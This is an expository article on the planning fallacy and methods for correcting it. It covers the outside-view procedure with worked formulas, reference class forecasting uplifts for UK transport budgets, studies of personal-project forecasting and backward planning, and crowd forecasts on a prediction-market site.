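In the model, rewards change how much optimism is worthwhile. A reward for accurate prediction gives people more to lose from a false belief, while a reward for finishing fast makes an early finish more pleasant to expect. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that existing experiments fit both predictions, since incentives for accuracy reduced the bias and incentives for speed increased it. But the economists were explaining results that psychologists had already published, which is an easier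 test than predicting new ones.

Motives also help explain why observers in 1994 were not optimistic about other people's tasks, since they had nothing to gain from an early finish, but motives do not explain why the observers predicted dates that were too late. Roy argues that bias often appears without an obvious motive, and that features such as a task's length affect actors and observers more than their personal involvement does. Motives and neglect of the past may also work together, because someone who badly wants to finish early has a reason to focus on the plan rather than on earlier delays.

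### Wanting to impress

People could also predict early finish dates to make a good impression, without believing them. In 2006, Pezzo and colleagues reported that people who made their predictions anonymously did not show the bias. If that holds generally, many of the forecasts in this literature do not reflect what people believed, and so are not examples of the planning fallacy.

The 1994 experiments cannot rule out that students made optimistic predictions to impress the researchers, because the researchers always knew who had made each prediction. But a wish to impress does not easily explain why students who expected an accuracy check were no more cautious, or why so many thesis students missed even their worst-case dates, which they could have set late without embarrassment.

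Wanting to look capable would explain why people are less optimistic about other people's tasks, and Jarrett suggests that it may contribute to the optimism of groups. It does not explain why people overestimate how long short tasks will take, since expecting to take three times as long as necessary to sort a deck of cards does not make a person look more capable.

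## How does one take the outside view, and does it improve forecasts?

In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure that combines the outside view with what an expert knows about the case at hand. They thought that experts' intuitions, though biased, contain a lot of useful information.

### The five steps

Their main example is a publisher who wants to know how many copies a new book will sell.

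1. Choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes the expert knows or can estimate. For a novel, this could be other hardcover novels.
2. Assess how outcomes varied within the class. The expert estimates the average and the spread, for example by saying what share of such books sell more than 15,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the particulars of the case, such as the plot and style of the manuscript.
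4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes. The measure is the correlation $r$ between the two.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, using the formula

$$\text{forecast} = \text{class mean} + r \times (\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{class mean}).$$

If the expert guesses 12,000 copies, books of this kind sell 4,000 on average, and $r$ is 0.6, the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

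Few publishers could state the correlation $r$ between their predictions and actual sales. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking how often the expert could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more. If the expert would be right for a proportion $p$ of pairs, $2p-1$ is a rough substitute for $r$. An expert who is right 80% of the time gets 0.6, and one who is right half the time gets 0, which makes the forecast equal to the class average. They warned that experts may overestimate their accuracy, because past outcomes look more predictable in hindsight and strong hunches that came true are easy to remember.

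The last step is needed because people tend to make their predictions as extreme as their impressions. An editor who finds a novel more impressive than 95% of those they have read will probably predict sales in the top 5%, which would make sense only if impressions predicted sales perfectly. Corrected forecasts will almost never pick out a bestseller, and an expert might object to this. Kahneman and Tversky accepted the limitation, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional.

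The correlation also determines how uncertain the forecast is. Under standard statistical assumptions, the likely range for one case is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as wide as the range for the class. With a correlation of 0.4, knowing the case therefore narrows the range by only about 8%. People usually give ranges that are much too narrow. When they are 98% sure that the true value lies within their range, it typically falls outside more than a quarter of the time.

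### Why the formula fits plans badly

The curriculum team expected to need about 24 months, while the comparable teams that finished had taken seven to ten years. Take the middle of that range, 102 months, as the class mean, and suppose that such guesses have a correlation of 0.2 with outcomes. The forecast is then

$$102 + 0.2 \times (24 - 102) \approx 86 \text{ months},$$

if the project finishes at all. The class mean leaves out the teams that gave up.

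This forecast is much better than 24 months, but the formula assumes that the guess matches the team's standing among similar teams, as the editor's guess matched the novel's standing among novels. The expert had rated the team slightly below average, so a matching guess would have been slightly longer than 102 months. A guess of 108, for example, gives a forecast of 103. The team's guess of 24 months came from its plan, and no similar team had finished in less than 84, so the guess contained no information about whether this team was faster than the others. Yet it shortened the forecast by 16 months.

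The formula corrects predictions that are too extreme in either direction, but it can leave much of a bias that everyone shares, and a higher correlation can leave more of it. In the 1994 experiments, the thesis students' best estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual times, but averaged 33.9 days when the students took an average of 55.5. Even if the students had known that average and applied the formula, their forecasts would have averaged 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 39 days, still more than two weeks too early.

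One solution is to forecast the overrun instead of the total, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested for projects whose costs are hard to compare. This also deals with shared optimism. A student who usually finishes three weeks after their best estimate can add three weeks to their next estimate without comparing the new thesis with others.

### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster can usually think of several reference classes. The class of all hardcover novels is large enough to show how sales vary, but may be too mixed to help much in predicting one book's sales. Other books by the same author are a more natural comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new book could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them did. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise. They gave no rule for choosing, so two careful forecasters could follow the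 same procedure and get different answers.

They also admitted that some problems have no useful class, or only an indirect one. To forecast England's share of the market for a future form of urban transport, for example, they suggested starting from its share of other advanced technologies and adjusting for the trend. According to *Backward planning*, it is relatively rare that forecasters can readily identify comparable projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, was more hopeful, because most projects that are new to an organisation use technology that others have already used. A city building its first tramway can look at other cities' tramways.

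*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding good projects with valid data as the hardest and most time-consuming part of taking the outside view. It adds that a forecast based on past projects may miss an extreme outcome that has no precedent.

Kahneman and Tversky had tried their methods enough to think them feasible, but the evaluations that followed mostly tested simpler procedures.

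### Budgets for roads and railways

The best-known version of the outside view is Flyvbjerg's reference class forecasting, which he developed for the costs of large transport projects. After the UK Treasury told officials in 2003 to correct for optimism, the Department for Transport commissioned Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI to calculate how large the correction should be. They grouped completed projects by type, worked out how far each had exceeded its budget, and derived the percentage, or uplift, that planners should add to a new estimate.

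| Type of project | Past projects | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

The first recorded use was in 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risks and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament applied the rail uplifts instead. They estimated that the line would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

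This method forecasts overruns, so it avoids the 1977 formula's problem with shared optimism. It also leaves out most of the expert's judgment about the particular case. Every road gets the same uplift unless its managers can show that they estimate better than their colleagues did. The uplifts can therefore make road budgets right on average but cannot show which roads will go over budget.

In 2006, Flyvbjerg wrote that experimental research had shown reference class forecasting to be more accurate than conventional forecasting, but he cited Kahneman and Tversky, who had called their procedure untested. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) still found little empirical evidence on the method's accuracy. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the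 method with the most common traditional ones on data from real projects, and found that it performed best for both cost and time.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, objected that the few existing tests were retrospective, using projects that governments had already approved and completed. Park instead looked at what happened after the UK made the method compulsory. The average overrun on major projects fell from 38% to 5%. UK projects also exceeded their target for the probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while projects in the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell short by 17%.

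This is the best evidence that the method works in practice, but it has limits. The records of the earlier UK projects no longer existed, so Park took the 38% from an older Treasury study. A bigger budget also reduces overruns by itself. A project that costs £138 million exceeds a £100 million budget by 38%, but a £131 million budget by only 5%. The result suggests that budgets became more realistic on average, but it does not show that planners got better at telling expensive projects from cheap ones.

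### When the low estimate is deliberate

Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where planners underestimate on purpose to win approval. Cities compete for national funds, and a city that corrected its forecasts while the others did not would lose out. He wanted independent reviews of forecasts and penalties for people who consistently produce misleading ones.

Kahneman told Park that the method should also reduce deliberate bias, as long as an independent agency does the checking. Past overruns reflect both honest and dishonest estimates, so an uplift based on them corrects for both. But a planner who benefits from a low figure has no reason to apply the uplift voluntarily.

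If uplifts are compulsory, planners may lower their estimates further because they know someone will raise them. With a 40% uplift, for example, a planner who wants the final figure to be £100 million only has to submit about £71 million. Flyvbjerg also acknowledged that contractors may spend a larger reserve because it is there, and recommended tight contracts to prevent this.

### Personal projects

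People planning an essay or a house move can try to remember a few similar projects, though they don't have a database of 172. Friesdorf first tested whether reminding people of their past projects would change their predictions for the next one. In two studies with 322 participants, people on average recalled finishing past projects slightly later than they had predicted, but the reminder did not reliably change their new predictions.

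Friesdorf then tested a version of reference class forecasting in four studies with 1,425 participants. In the full version, people listed five or six similar projects and recalled how much earlier or later than expected they had finished each. They then saw their average and were told to use it unless they had better information. The table compares people who used the full version or a shortened one with people who simply made a prediction.

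| | Predicted days before deadline: simple prediction | With past projects | Average days late against prediction: simple prediction | With past projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first study | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| US adults, first study | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Students, second study | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| US adults, second study | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

Friesdorf concluded that the procedure made predictions less optimistic in three of the four studies. But when she compared predictions with actual finishing times, the bias was clearly smaller only in the two studies of US adults. In the first student study, the difference could be due to chance. In the second, a software error lost the predictions of everyone who did the full procedure, so the table instead shows a group that never saw its average. The lateness figures also cover only the participants who reported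 back and had finished, just over half of the total.

Accuracy did not reliably improve. In the second study of US adults, people who used past projects finished an average of 0.4 days earlier than they predicted, so they had overcorrected. The correlation between predictions and outcomes was between 0.33 and 0.50 in most groups, but only 0.09 in the group that did the full procedure with an initial prediction. The procedure changed the average prediction without helping people tell which of their projects would be late, as did the 1994 exercise that connected past assignments to the next one.

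People may not have used their past projects as intended. In the first study of US adults, those who did the full procedure recalled finishing past projects 0.8 days earlier than expected. This gave them no reason to predict a later date, but they did so anyway. Friesdorf suggested that the procedure may prompt a "blunt, uncalibrated adjustment". Participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted later dates.

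The same group finished about a day earlier than those who made a simple prediction, which accounts for more than half of the difference in bias between the two groups. Friesdorf had not expected this and could not explain it.

### Changing the inside view instead

Other methods try to improve the plan itself, so they can be used when there is no good reference class. For example, planning backward from the finished task may help people notice steps and obstacles that a forward plan would skip. *Backward planning* reports four experiments in which planning this way led people to predict later finishing dates. Only the last compared the predictions with outcomes, for 125 people who completed a project of their own.

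| Average days before deadline | Backward plan | Forward plan | No set direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Actual | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Backward planning almost eliminated the bias, but better prediction was only part of the reason. Compared with people who planned in no set direction, backward planners predicted nearly the same date and finished most of a day sooner. That difference in finishing times could be due to chance, in which case much of their advantage could be too. Individual errors varied by about the same amount in both groups.

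Similar methods have a mixed record. Breaking a task into parts reduced the bias in some studies but not in others, and making a detailed plan sometimes increased it. Asking people to think about obstacles has also had inconsistent results, perhaps because people who want to finish soon dismiss the obstacles they think of.

Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, proposed that how easily people think of obstacles also matters. They asked students to list either three or twelve thoughts about succeeding or failing in an upcoming exam. Listing twelve ways to fail had the same effect as listing three ways to succeed, presumably because students who struggle to list that many ways to fail conclude that failure is unlikely. If so, only a short list of reasons for failure should reduce optimism. However, Munnich and colleagues tried and failed in 2018 to reproduce the benefit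 of listing reasons for doing poorly. Their report is a brief conference abstract without a sample size or figures, so it is a reason for caution more than a refutation.

### Do observers take the outside view unprompted?

A simpler option than any of these procedures might be to ask somebody else, since observers in the 1994 experiments were not optimistic about other people's tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined this in *Crowds Believe in You*, using Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that anyone can post. The price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. They studied 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday.

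The final prices implied that 49.4% of these questions would end in a yes, but only 45.0% did, an overstatement of 4.4 percentage points. For questions about external events, such as elections and sports, the overstatement was 0.9 points. The contrast was similar when both types of question were posted by the same people, so differences in who posts them do not explain it.

Nearly all the markets opened at 50%. During the first day, observers lowered the price of external events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the price of people's own goals by only 0.8 points, although these also succeeded less than half the time. The person's own bets did not cause this, because prices were further above the actual success rate in markets where that person never traded. When the question was about something the person would not want, such as an illness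 or a relapse, observers lowered the price by 6.4 points.

The observers gave some weight to the past. Prices averaged 41% for people whose earlier questions had seldom ended in a yes and 54% for those whose questions often had. But unprompted, the observers did not apply the outside view to goals as they did to elections. They may have wanted the person to succeed, or taken the stated goal as evidence because they knew little else; Chen and colleagues could not tell which. Because the questions covered far more than finishing dates, the study is only indirect evidence about the planning fallacy.

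They also tried to correct the prices with a formula based on markets from before 2025. It reduced the average squared error of later forecasts about people's own futures by only 1.5%, which could be due to chance. Most of the error came from the crowd's difficulty in telling who would succeed, and the people who had posted the questions knew the most about that. Their bets accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the right answer, nearly half of it on the last day.
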